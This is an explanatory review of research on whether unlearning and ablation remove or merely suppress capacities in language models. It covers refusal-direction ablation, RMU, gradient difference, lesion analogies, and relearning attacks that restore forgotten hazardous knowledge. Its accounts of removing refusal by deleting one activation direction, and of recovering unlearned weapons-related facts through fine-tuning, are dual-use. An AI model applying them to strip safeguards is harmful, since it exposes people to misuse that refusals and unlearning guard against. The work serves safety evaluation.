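# Suppression or removal: whether language models recover what ablation and unlearning take away

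## Interventions on language models and the argument from dissociation

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it learns grammar, but also facts, programming and some grasp of what people approve of. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines requests for harmful help. Developers and researchers sometimes want to remove some of what a model has learned. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. *Ablation* means deleting, zeroing or projecting out part of a network to see what the model then fails to do.

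People intervene on language models for different reasons. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace much of the demand for unlearning to law. European data protection rules give people a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over articles in their training text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) start from misuse, such as a model that helps someone plan a cyber-attack or build a biological weapon. Developers could filter out the dangerous text and train again, but Deeb and Roger consider that impractical because the datasets are so large. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, disable a part to find out what it did.

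After any of these interventions, a model may still contain knowledge or an ability that it no longer shows. Lost performance often returns with a little further training. In Deeb and Roger's tests, it returned to 88% of its earlier level. This difficulty also matters for an argument borrowed from neurology, that two abilities are separate if damage can remove either one and leave the other.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

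The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 8 billion weights is stored as a file of 8 billion numbers arranged in tables (matrices). During training, a program feeds the model text and computes the *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, whatever anyone types into the model.

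*Activations* are the numbers the network computes using those weights while it processes a particular input. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer of the network takes these vectors as input and adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Many suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. For example, a vector that extends far in one direction might indicate that a text is French, while another direction might correspond to cheerfulness.

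*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples, using the same procedure and the same weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant that refuses some requests. Researchers use it both to take performance away and to test whether they can get it back.

An intervention can act on a model's weights or on its activations. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have lost language after brain injury. It likens ablation to working on a model's hardware, and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, to working on its software. The analogy is useful but loose, because some changes to activations are exactly equivalent to changes to weights, including one of the three methods below.

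### Three ways to take something out

Most unlearning methods need a *forget set*, the text whose content the model should lose, and a *retain set*, the text whose content it should keep. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, the forget set consisted of twentieth-century events with their years, and the retain set was ordinary educational text from the web. Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as a model that gives the same outputs as one trained on everything except the forget set.

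*Gradient difference* is the most direct attempt. If training lowers the loss on a text, running the procedure backwards should raise it, and this reversed training goes by the name of gradient ascent. Used alone it does a lot of damage. The loss has no ceiling, so the weights can go on moving until the model writes nonsense on every subject, and Ren and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. The quantity to minimise is

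Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain),

where the number α sets how much the retain set counts. With α at zero, only gradient ascent remains. The two terms can pull the same weights in opposite directions, so anyone who uses the method has to settle for a compromise. In their main results Deeb and Roger accepted only versions in which accuracy on the retained material had dropped by 5% or less.

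The forget side of the formula rewards only making the forgotten text improbable. A change to the model could satisfy it either by erasing the fact from the weights or by leaving the fact there and blocking its route to the output.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) also changes the weights by further training, but it targets the activations in some of the model's layers. Training pushes those activations towards a random direction when the input comes from the forget set, and holds them where they were when the input is harmless. The later layers then receive something close to noise instead of the usual representation of, say, a virus, and the model's answers on that subject get worse.

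In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify the two methods by what their designers intended. They count gradient ascent and related methods as attempts at removal. They place RMU among the methods designed only to keep the material from affecting the output, even if the model still encodes it. They also report growing doubt about whether the methods in the first group achieve removal.

*Directional ablation* requires no training. It picks one direction in the space of activations and removes the part of each activation that lies along it. Similarly, if every east-west coordinate on a map were set to zero, the points would fall onto a single north-south line, and the map would no longer show which towns lay to the east. A language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place. The same operation can be applied to the weights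 by editing the matrices that write into the residual stream so that they can no longer write along that direction. The two versions are mathematically equivalent and produce the same outputs.

The best-known use of the method concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. In each model, deleting a single direction from the activations made refusals far rarer. Adding the same direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

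The result is interesting here because little else changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, on which all five models' scores fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

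They also say that they do not know what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of deleting it, and the direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger". The difference matters for an argument about values. A model that has lost only a switch for refusing may still recognise a harmful request, but one that has lost its representation of harm has also lost some knowledge, and a mathematics test would hardly detect that loss.

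Later work favours the first reading but complicates it. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while a manipulative prompt suppresses the refusal. The summary also says that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline or wrongly decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The corresponding directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing activations along any of them raised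 refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Deleting the safety direction left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests unrelated to safety. The single direction is therefore useful for controlling refusals of harmful requests but does not capture everything that refusal involves.

### Lesions and dissociations

In medicine, a *lesion* is an area of damaged tissue. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists have worked out what different parts of the brain do by noting which abilities a patient has lost and where the damage lies. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned five models of about a billion weights each by setting weights to zero, then scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Lesions in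 the attention parts, which carry information from one token to another, mostly harmed fluency and the form of words. Lesions in the feed-forward parts, which process each token by itself, more often produced vague or off-topic text. Unlike a neurologist studying strokes, a researcher with a language model can choose the lesion, repeat it and reverse it from a saved copy.

A *single dissociation* is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. By itself it proves little, because the spared ability may be the easier one, and a generally weakened system fails at hard tasks first. In a *double dissociation*, one lesion impairs ability A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the harder ability should have suffered both times. Neuropsychologists conclude that the two damaged areas have what *Neuropsychological assessment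 methodology revisited* calls "relative functional independence."

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) reviews experiments on a classic pair of patients, D.F. and R.V. D.F. had damage towards the underside of the brain, in areas used to recognize shapes. She could not report the angle of a slot in front of her, or turn a card to match it from a distance. But when the experimenters asked her to put the card through the slot, her hand began to rotate the right way as soon as it moved. R.V. had damage to both parietal lobes, higher up and towards the back of the head, and she had the reverse problem.

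One experiment tested both women with the same flat, irregular shapes, which a person can pick up securely only by placing finger and thumb at suitable points on the edge. D.F. placed her fingers well but could not tell the shapes apart. R.V. told them apart readily but put her fingers in the wrong places, and the objects often slipped from her grasp. Milner and his colleague Goodale took D.F.'s case as a main inspiration for their theory that the brain has one visual pathway for perception and another for guiding action. The patients do not fit this division neatly, however. Brain scans have since shown that D.F. also has some parietal damage, and *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (Hesse, Ball and Schenk, 2014) raises the possibility that she has optic ataxia, the disorder that R.V. had.

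### The argument about values

*Value knowledge* is a model's ability to say or represent what people value and which acts are wrong. Researchers can test it by having a model complete a sentence. For example, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model is more likely to continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". *Value-driven behaviour* is behaviour that accords with those values, such as refusing to help with harm.

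Brain damage can impair people's social conduct while leaving much of their cognitive ability intact. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes EVR, a company comptroller who had surgery to remove a brain tumour. He performed normally on cognitive tests afterwards. He had learned social rules and followed them for most of his life, but after the brain damage he no longer followed them in real situations, and he went bankrupt and lost his wife and friends. His case is a single dissociation, whereas the value argument requires a double dissociation in a language model.

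According to the argument from dissociation, if one intervention abolishes a model's value-driven behaviour but spares its knowledge of human values, and another abolishes the knowledge but spares the behaviour, then each can operate without the other. The two therefore depend on at least partly different things in the network, and a model could know human values without acting on them.

The closest published experiment is in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), where Orgad, Wei and colleagues compare their method to lesion studies. They zeroed the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. The models largely lost the ability to write harmful text, even when they could not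 refuse, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Generating harmful text and refusing to do so could each be impaired without the other. The same technique failed to remove factual knowledge cleanly, which suggests that the separation reflects how the models generate harmful text and is not an artifact of the technique.

This result is close to the value argument but is not an instance of it. The argument needs a model whose good conduct disappears, whereas these models lost an ability to do harm, so their conduct if anything improved. Orgad and colleagues also conclude that much of the underlying knowledge survived the lesion, because fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability.

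Refusal looks like a better candidate for the first half of the argument, since it is good conduct of a sort and Arditi and colleagues made it nearly vanish. But the version of directional ablation that edits activations leaves the weights unchanged. Everything the model learned about when and how to refuse is still in those weights, and the refusals return as soon as the editing stops. The version that edits the weights gives exactly the same outputs, so a tester who sees only the model's answers cannot tell which version is in use. Any experiment that infers separate capacities from lost performance is open to the same doubt, because the intervention may have stopped the capacity from showing without removing it.

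## What it means to remove a capacity, suppress it or recover it

An intervention targets a *capacity*, meaning whatever in the model underlies a kind of performance, whether knowledge of facts or a tendency to behave in some way. When researchers report that a capacity is gone, they can mean that the model no longer produces the performance, that its weights no longer contain the information behind the performance, or that the model needs as much training to regain the performance as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

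*Suppression* eliminates a model's performance on a task but leaves what it learned for that task in the weights, whereas *removal* eliminates what it learned as well. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) imagine a network that reads handwritten digits and has to forget the number 9. Its owner deletes the output for 9, so the network classifies every 9 as some other digit, but the layers underneath may still recognise a 9. Golatkar and colleagues tested this method, which they call "Hiding", on networks that recognise objects and celebrities' faces. The networks got every picture in the deleted category wrong, but a little retraining quickly restored their ability to recognise it.

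An intervention can overshoot removal by making a model perform worse than if it had never been trained on the data. When Golatkar and colleagues trained a network without 100 of the pictures of one celebrity, it still recognised about 85% of those pictures, because it had seen others of the same person. An intervention that reduced this figure to zero would have overshot. This can happen in language models too. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the forget set, using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, models unlearned with gradient ascent or a related method were 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model. Methods that aim to restore the predictions the model would have made without the forget set came within about 0.1.

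### Information in the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining a different history. The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. In the imagined history, it was founded in 1949, and all the training text agrees. Developers train a model on the text from each history and apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the information, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two histories, though they may differ by chance because training involves random choices.

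In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ is the model's weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The method U fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, learning the right one provides one bit of information. Someone who could always work out the right year from the weights would get the whole bit from them, and someone who could do so 70% of the time would get about 0.12 bits. If the mutual information is zero, no examination of the weights can identify the right year more reliably than a coin toss.

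This standard is much stricter than requiring that the model stop showing the capacity, because it covers every possible way of reading the weights, including ways that nobody has invented yet and that the model never uses.

The standard works only for answers that can't be guessed from general knowledge. If asked which century the WHO was founded in, a model with some general knowledge of modern history would favour the twentieth, even if its training text had never mentioned the WHO. Its weights would therefore contain information about the answer, and no method could remove all of it without destroying the general knowledge too. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict the definition to questions like whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949.

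Golatkar and colleagues address the same problem by using a network trained without the forget set as their standard for comparison. They count only information that the retained data could not have supplied. For example, a person who has seen other faces can infer that the faces in a forget set probably have two eyes, so they don't count that information.

Both definitions concern the range of weights that a procedure might produce, but a tester usually has only one model. Each training step depends on an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same average. Training with or without a disputed example could therefore produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude from this, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, that unlearning is well defined only for the procedure, not for the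 weights it produces. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), even retraining a model from scratch does not prove to an outsider that a company has unlearned anything.

An auditor who can run the procedure can test more directly whether information survived. The method in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) is to choose at random which batches go into the forget set, train the model, run the unlearning, and try to guess the choice from the finished model. If the guesses beat chance over many rounds, information survived. Guesses at chance level are weaker evidence of removal, since the auditor may just be bad at guessing. Training a large language model that many times would be too expensive, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from how an altered model responds to further training.

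### Savings

*Savings* are the share of training that an altered model needs less than a comparable model that never learned the capacity:

Savings = 1 − n(altered) / n(never-trained),

where n is the amount of training needed to reach a fixed score. If both models need the same amount, savings are 0. If the altered model reaches the score without any training, they are 1. They are negative if the altered model needs more training than the one that starts with nothing.

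The comparison model, or *never-trained baseline*, is necessary because if a model regains a fact after 50 steps of fine-tuning, we can't tell from that number alone whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it afresh. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a test because it usually comes without this baseline. Golatkar and colleagues did include one. They counted how many passes through the forgotten pictures each network needed to relearn them, and compared the counts with that of a network that had never seen the pictures.

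Even with a good baseline, savings can be a misleading measure of how much information remains in a model. Some researchers have developed methods specifically to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, and a model treated this way might show no savings even though every fact was still in its weights. The same could happen after clumsy damage that makes a model slower to learn anything. Conversely, a model might have lost every fact in a set of medical questions but retained the vocabulary and the style of question, and so relearn the facts faster than a baseline that had never been trained on either. To avoid this, the baseline should resemble the altered model in everything except the capacity under test.

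### Recovery and generalisation

If a model improves on lost material after further training, the improvement may not depend on what it used to know. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) studied small neural networks that had learned a set of items and then retrained on only some of them. Performance improved on the other items too. The paper distinguished two effects that earlier explanations had treated as one. *Recovery* depends on the original learning, while *generalisation* does not and can account for part of such an improvement. For example, a network that practises the past tenses of "walk" and "talk" will probably do better on "stalk", whether or not it had learned that verb before.

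Atkins and Murre found that networks with a hidden layer between input and output could show recovery without any generalisation. When they varied the learning conditions, recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

Practice on one item can restore an unrelated one. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) explains this with a network that has only two weights, so each state of the network is a point on a plane. The points at which the network gets one association right form a line. The points for a second association form another line, and the network gets both right only where the lines cross. In this model, forgetting is a random push away from the crossing. Relearning the first association moves the network to the nearest point on the first line, which brings it closer to the crossing and usually closer to the second line too.

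With two weights, this helped the second association 68% of the time. Stone and Jupp proved that the probability approaches 1 as the network grows, if the number of associations grows too. In networks with 100 weights and 100 associations, relearning half of the associations removed about half of the error on the others. Learning the same number of new associations helped less on average, as one would expect if the benefit came from the earlier learning. In Stone and Jupp's extreme example, relearning to unicycle could improve a person's French if the same neurons stored both.

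These networks are linear and tiny, so their percentages don't carry over to language models. But the mechanism only requires that many items share the same weights, as they do in language models. To tell recovery from generalisation, a researcher can give a never-trained baseline the same further training as the altered model. The baseline's gain measures generalisation, and any gain the altered model makes beyond that is recovery.

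A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because the information may still be intact. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), the same two researchers changed only how the network forgot, shrinking all the weights by the same factor instead of adding random noise. Relearning half of the associations now made the other half worse on average. Yet the network had not really lost anything, because multiplying all its weights by a single number would have restored perfect performance. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test, which retrains a model on some of the lost facts and tests it on others, could also fail to reveal information that remains. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might do nothing for the rest.

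### Recovery with help from an intact model

Some experiments restore a model's performance on a task by copying in activations or weights from another model that can still do it. The copied activations or weights may themselves supply the capacity, so the recovery doesn't show that the first model had kept it.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 ways of making an image classifier forget a category. They showed the same picture to the original network and the altered one, and found the features in a middle layer that signalled the forgotten category. They then moved those features in the altered network towards their original values, by ten times the difference between the two networks. If the altered network now named the category, they concluded that the method had only suppressed it. Most methods failed this test, as did retraining the network without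 the category. Moving the features raised the retrained network's accuracy on pictures of birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to the network's earlier training on a huge collection of images, which had already taught it what birds look like. They may be right, but the test cannot show it. The original network had already recognised the bird, and the patch passed that result to the altered network, which only had to turn a strong "bird" signal into the right label.

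The test can also wrongly suggest that a capacity is gone. One method, which resets whole layers, had a restored accuracy of 0% everywhere, and Jang and colleagues count it as true deletion. But a reset layer might be unable to process the donor's signals even if the rest of the network still contains the capacity.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replace all of a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original model. They note that this is equivalent to running the original model's lower layers followed by the fine-tuned model's upper layers. If the old behaviour returns, the upper layers can evidently still use the old representations. The result does not show what the fine-tuned model's lower layers retain, because they were not used. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*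 (2024) includes experiments that instead restore an unlearned model's original weights layer by layer. This can show where unlearning changed the model, but restoring the weights also restores their old content.

Copying in the opposite direction is more informative. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) insert activations from the altered model into the intact one. Because the intact model can already produce the answer itself, they first insert activations from a never-trained baseline and keep only the layers where this makes the right answer clearly less likely. The altered model then gets a score from 0, if its activations work as well as the intact model's own, to 1, if they work as poorly as the baseline's. This fixes the worst of the donor problem, but the method still examines only the activations that particular prompts produce,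 so it could miss information in the weights that those prompts do not elicit.

The new text used in fine-tuning may also contain the answer. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning also produces a new model instead of probing the old one, and a stricter test would change only the prompt. But a prompt can give away the answer too. With any of these methods, researchers need to ask whether a model that had never learned the answer would perform as well with the same help.

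### Hard cases

Suppose that an unlearning method encrypts a fact inside the weights and discards the key. The model can no longer state the fact, and it would presumably relearn it no faster than a model that had never known it. Whether the information is gone depends on the encryption. If the fact is a year, either 1948 or 1949, the method could write 1948 as 0 and 1949 as 1, swap the digit if a coin toss comes up heads, then store the digit and discard the result of the toss. The stored digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever year is correct, so its mutual information with the answer is zero. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the method has removed the fact, even though it computed the stored digit from the fact. Claude Shannon found the general conditions for this kind of secrecy, and *Characterizing High-Dimensional Optical Systems with Applications in Compressive Sensing* (2018)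 summarises them.

Most everyday encryption uses a short key for a long text. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key until sensible text came out, so the mutual information remains high. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure for observers whose powers are limited:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

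V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. H_V is the lowest average prediction error these methods can achieve, either without seeing X (written ∅) or after seeing it. The formula gives ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but a value close to zero if V contains only realistic methods and X is well encrypted.

Usable information seems a better standard for a capacity than ordinary mutual information, which, as Golatkar and colleagues concede, assumes an attacker who could simulate every possible training run of the network. If the model cannot use a fact, and no feasible retraining would let it, the fact affects nothing the model does or could be made to do. It then makes sense to count the capacity as removed, though a better attack could prove this wrong.

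A model may be able to infer a deleted fact from facts it still has. A developer might delete the founding year of the WHO but leave in the model the fact that the organization celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023, from which the model can calculate the year. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) cites several benchmarks in which models often reconstructed a removed fact by another chain of reasoning. A correct answer of this kind does not show that anything survived from the deleted text, because a never-trained baseline that had read about the anniversary could also work out the year without further training. The savings formula would then divide by zero, which is appropriate because the baseline lacks nothing that the altered model could have retained. A developer who wants to prevent the model from giving the year needs a larger forget set that includes the facts that imply it.

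Skills and tendencies do not fit Deeb and Roger's definition well, because there is no single answer to substitute for Y. They say their test does not cover skills such as coding, which are hard to divide into parts that can be learned independently. If Y stood for whether the model ever trained on code, any trace of its history would count, including odd gaps left by the unlearning itself. Golatkar and colleagues found that fine-tuning with random labels could make the forgotten pictures stand out more than before. Similarly, a model might show signs that it was once able to program even if it no longer can.

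Savings are more suitable here because they require only a score and a baseline. Practising some coding problems helps a model solve others, so any relearning test will involve a lot of generalisation, and recovery will show up only as a difference from the baseline. Savings are harder to measure for simple tendencies such as refusal, because a model that already understands which requests are harmful might learn to refuse them from a handful of examples. If the baseline learns that quickly, the altered model has little room to be faster, and a small error in the number of examples either model needs changes the savings a great deal.

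Finally, some ablations act only while a switch is on as the model runs, such as the version of directional ablation that edits activations. When refusals return after the switch is turned off, we learn nothing about the network, because the intervention was reversible by construction. The savings depend on what counts as the altered model. With the switch off, the model needs no retraining and savings are 1, but if the switch stays on during retraining, the model has to learn a way to refuse that the ablation doesn't block, which could take a long time.

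The equivalent edit to the weights subtracts from certain matrices everything they write along the chosen direction. The file no longer contains that information, and nobody can simply restore it without a saved copy, although most of what the model learned about refusing is still there. So two models can behave identically on every input while one retains more of the original learning.

### Two kinds or a scale

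Jang and colleagues distinguish deletion, after which no layer represents the category, from suppression, in which middle layers still represent it but something masks it at the output. The difference affects what retraining recovers. Undoing a single block can restore everything it suppressed, including items left out of the retraining. If the intervention destroyed the items and they are independent of one another, the model has to relearn each one.

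Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also distinguish two kinds of forgetting, reversible and irreversible. They call forgetting reversible if retraining brings performance on the forget set back to about its original level. They limit the retraining data to the size of the forget set, so some forgetting they classify as irreversible might be reversible with more data. Their definition also allows for recovery that is not quite complete. In one test, a model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 71.0% and then rose to roughly 77%, which they reasonably classify as reversible.

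The argument for a scale is that a network can hold more or less information about a fact. If the best possible reading of the weights gives the right founding year 70% of the time, the fact is only partly gone. Golatkar and colleagues could keep reducing the information left in a network, but the network lost more accuracy as they did. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts a middle level between suppressed output and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker but still partly recoverable. Lee and colleagues' scores also rise with the share of the forget set that a model has never seen, from between 0.10 and 0.15 for models that had never seen 10% of it to between 0.46 and 0.50 for models that had never seen half.

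However, those intermediate scores are weaker evidence for a scale than they look. A model that scored about 0.5 had never seen half of the facts and had seen the other half in full. Its score is an average over the two halves, so no single fact need have been half removed. An average savings figure has the same ambiguity, and only results for individual items can resolve it.

The two views concern different questions. The first is how much of the original learning remains, which is a matter of degree; removal means that none does. The second is what mechanism keeps the remaining learning from showing. Intact knowledge that is blocked differs from knowledge that has partly decayed, even if the two models have the same savings. An intervention can easily destroy some of what the model had learned and block the rest.

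## Recovery of unlearned facts by training on other data

Retraining a model on the facts it has lost can teach them again, so it is more informative to train the model on other material and test whether the lost facts return. Several groups have done this with language models, and most found that unlearned facts return. Their experiments vary considerably in how well they rule out that the model guessed the facts or inferred them from the new text.

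### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger built their test from facts that are almost unrelated to one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out when the arcade game Pac-Man appeared. They split each collection into five parts of 157 facts, using four parts (628 facts) as a training set, T, and the fifth as a test set, V. They made the model unlearn both sets, retrained it on T alone, and tested it on V. Retraining on T would restore the model's answers on V if the unlearning had merely blocked all questions of this kind, but not if it had erased the facts.

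Three of the collections contained facts the model had learned in pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. One listed twentieth-century events and their years. Another came from MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects, which Deeb and Roger sorted into ten categories with little in common. They put four categories in T and one in V, and used the other five as the retain set. The third came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Many of these questions overlap or test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785.

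Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They applied gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, such as sentences saying that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, 1973 or 1978. They wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning, but as four-option multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. This made it harder for a method to succeed by blocking the facts in only one format.

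Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's in all three collections. In one series of runs on the years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model that RMU's developers had unlearned and released.

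The model probably could not have learned the years in V from T. This is less clear for the MMLU questions, because some of them require reasoning or judgement that practice in another subject might improve.

### Allowing for guesses

The 88% is a *recovery rate*, which Deeb and Roger define as

Recovery rate = A(unlearned) / A(original),

where A is a model's accuracy on V after retraining on T. They retrain the original model as well, since practice with multiple-choice questions might raise any model's score.

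The ratio gives credit for guesses. With four options, a model that knows none of the answers will still get about 25% right. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Original model | Unlearned model | Recovery rate | Recovery rate above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 66% | 88% | 82% |
| 50% | 44% | 88% | 76% |
| 75% | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

The last column subtracts 25 percentage points, the accuracy expected from guessing, from both accuracies before dividing. If each model guesses evenly whenever it does not know, the result is the ratio of the numbers of facts the two models know. The correction lowers a recovery rate of 88% to 82% or 76%, depending on the original model's accuracy. It matters more for low rates, because without it a model that has recovered nothing can have a recovery rate of 33% or even 50%. Deeb and Roger's main result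 still holds, since guessing alone could produce a rate of 88% only if the original model had scored below 29%.

Recovery can also be measured from a baseline other than chance. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets zero at the unlearned model's level before retraining and one at the original model's level, which measures how much of the damage the retraining undid. But if unlearning pushed the model below the level of a never-trained model, returning to that level counts as recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which reuses Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate a newer method, compares models that start from nearly the same accuracy, because gains from different starting points are hard to interpret.

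A better floor would be the score that a model never trained on the facts gets after the same retraining. No one has a version of Llama 3 trained on everything except the dates in V, but such a baseline is easy to get for facts that researchers invent.

### Invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger's fourth collection paired random names with random birth years. To check that these facts were independent, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, a little above chance, so training on T teaches a model almost nothing about V.

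They then fine-tuned a model on the birthdays, unlearned them and retrained the model on T. After RMU, the model recovered most of the birthdays. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to no recovery because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original model had scored 90%, for instance, a rate of 35% would mean 31.5% correct, almost exactly the score of the model that had never learned the birthdays.

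An earlier version of this experiment showed recovery after all three methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, so the items were not fully independent. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays behaved differently from the facts learned in pretraining because fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to undo. If they are right, tests that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more thorough than it would be in practice. However, they tested only one set of invented facts. They also warn that a failure to recover facts does not prove that the facts are gone, because the two methods may have hidden the birthdays in a way that training on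 T could not reverse.

They checked whether the test could find facts that were certainly still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The facts they wanted the model to keep were also birthdays, which pushed it towards blocking particular people's birthdays rather than all birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%.

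Everything the first half had learned was still in place, so this was suppression by construction, and the test detected it. This makes it somewhat less likely that the test missed the birthdays in the ordinary experiment. But this was one artificial model, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result applies to facts suppressed in more natural ways.

### Loosely related text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months before Deeb and Roger's paper, showed that a model could recover unlearned material after retraining on text only loosely related to that material. The retraining text left out the answers to the test questions, a precaution that earlier work had not always taken. One earlier test, for example, retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions that those books answer, such as who Harry's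 friends are.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion weights, forget ten authors. They then chose one book by each author and removed every item that mentioned it from the retraining text. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to continue a list of the author's books, the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After retraining on items that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it again produced "Le Petit Sultan", a title that was not in the retraining text and that nobody could guess.

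In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on text from and about the Harry Potter novels and then made it unlearn that text. They retrained the model on excerpts, leaving out every sentence with the word "Hermione" or "Granger". When they asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained one answered "Hermione Granger". The name did not come from the excerpts, so the model had learned it earlier, either in pretraining or in the first training on Harry Potter text.

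In both experiments, the missing words came back more than 70% of the time after shallow unlearning, but less often as the unlearning went on for longer. More retraining did not always help, since success on the invented authors declined after about 40 steps. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that facts added by fine-tuning are not always recoverable, and it suggests that recovery depends on how much unlearning the developers do.

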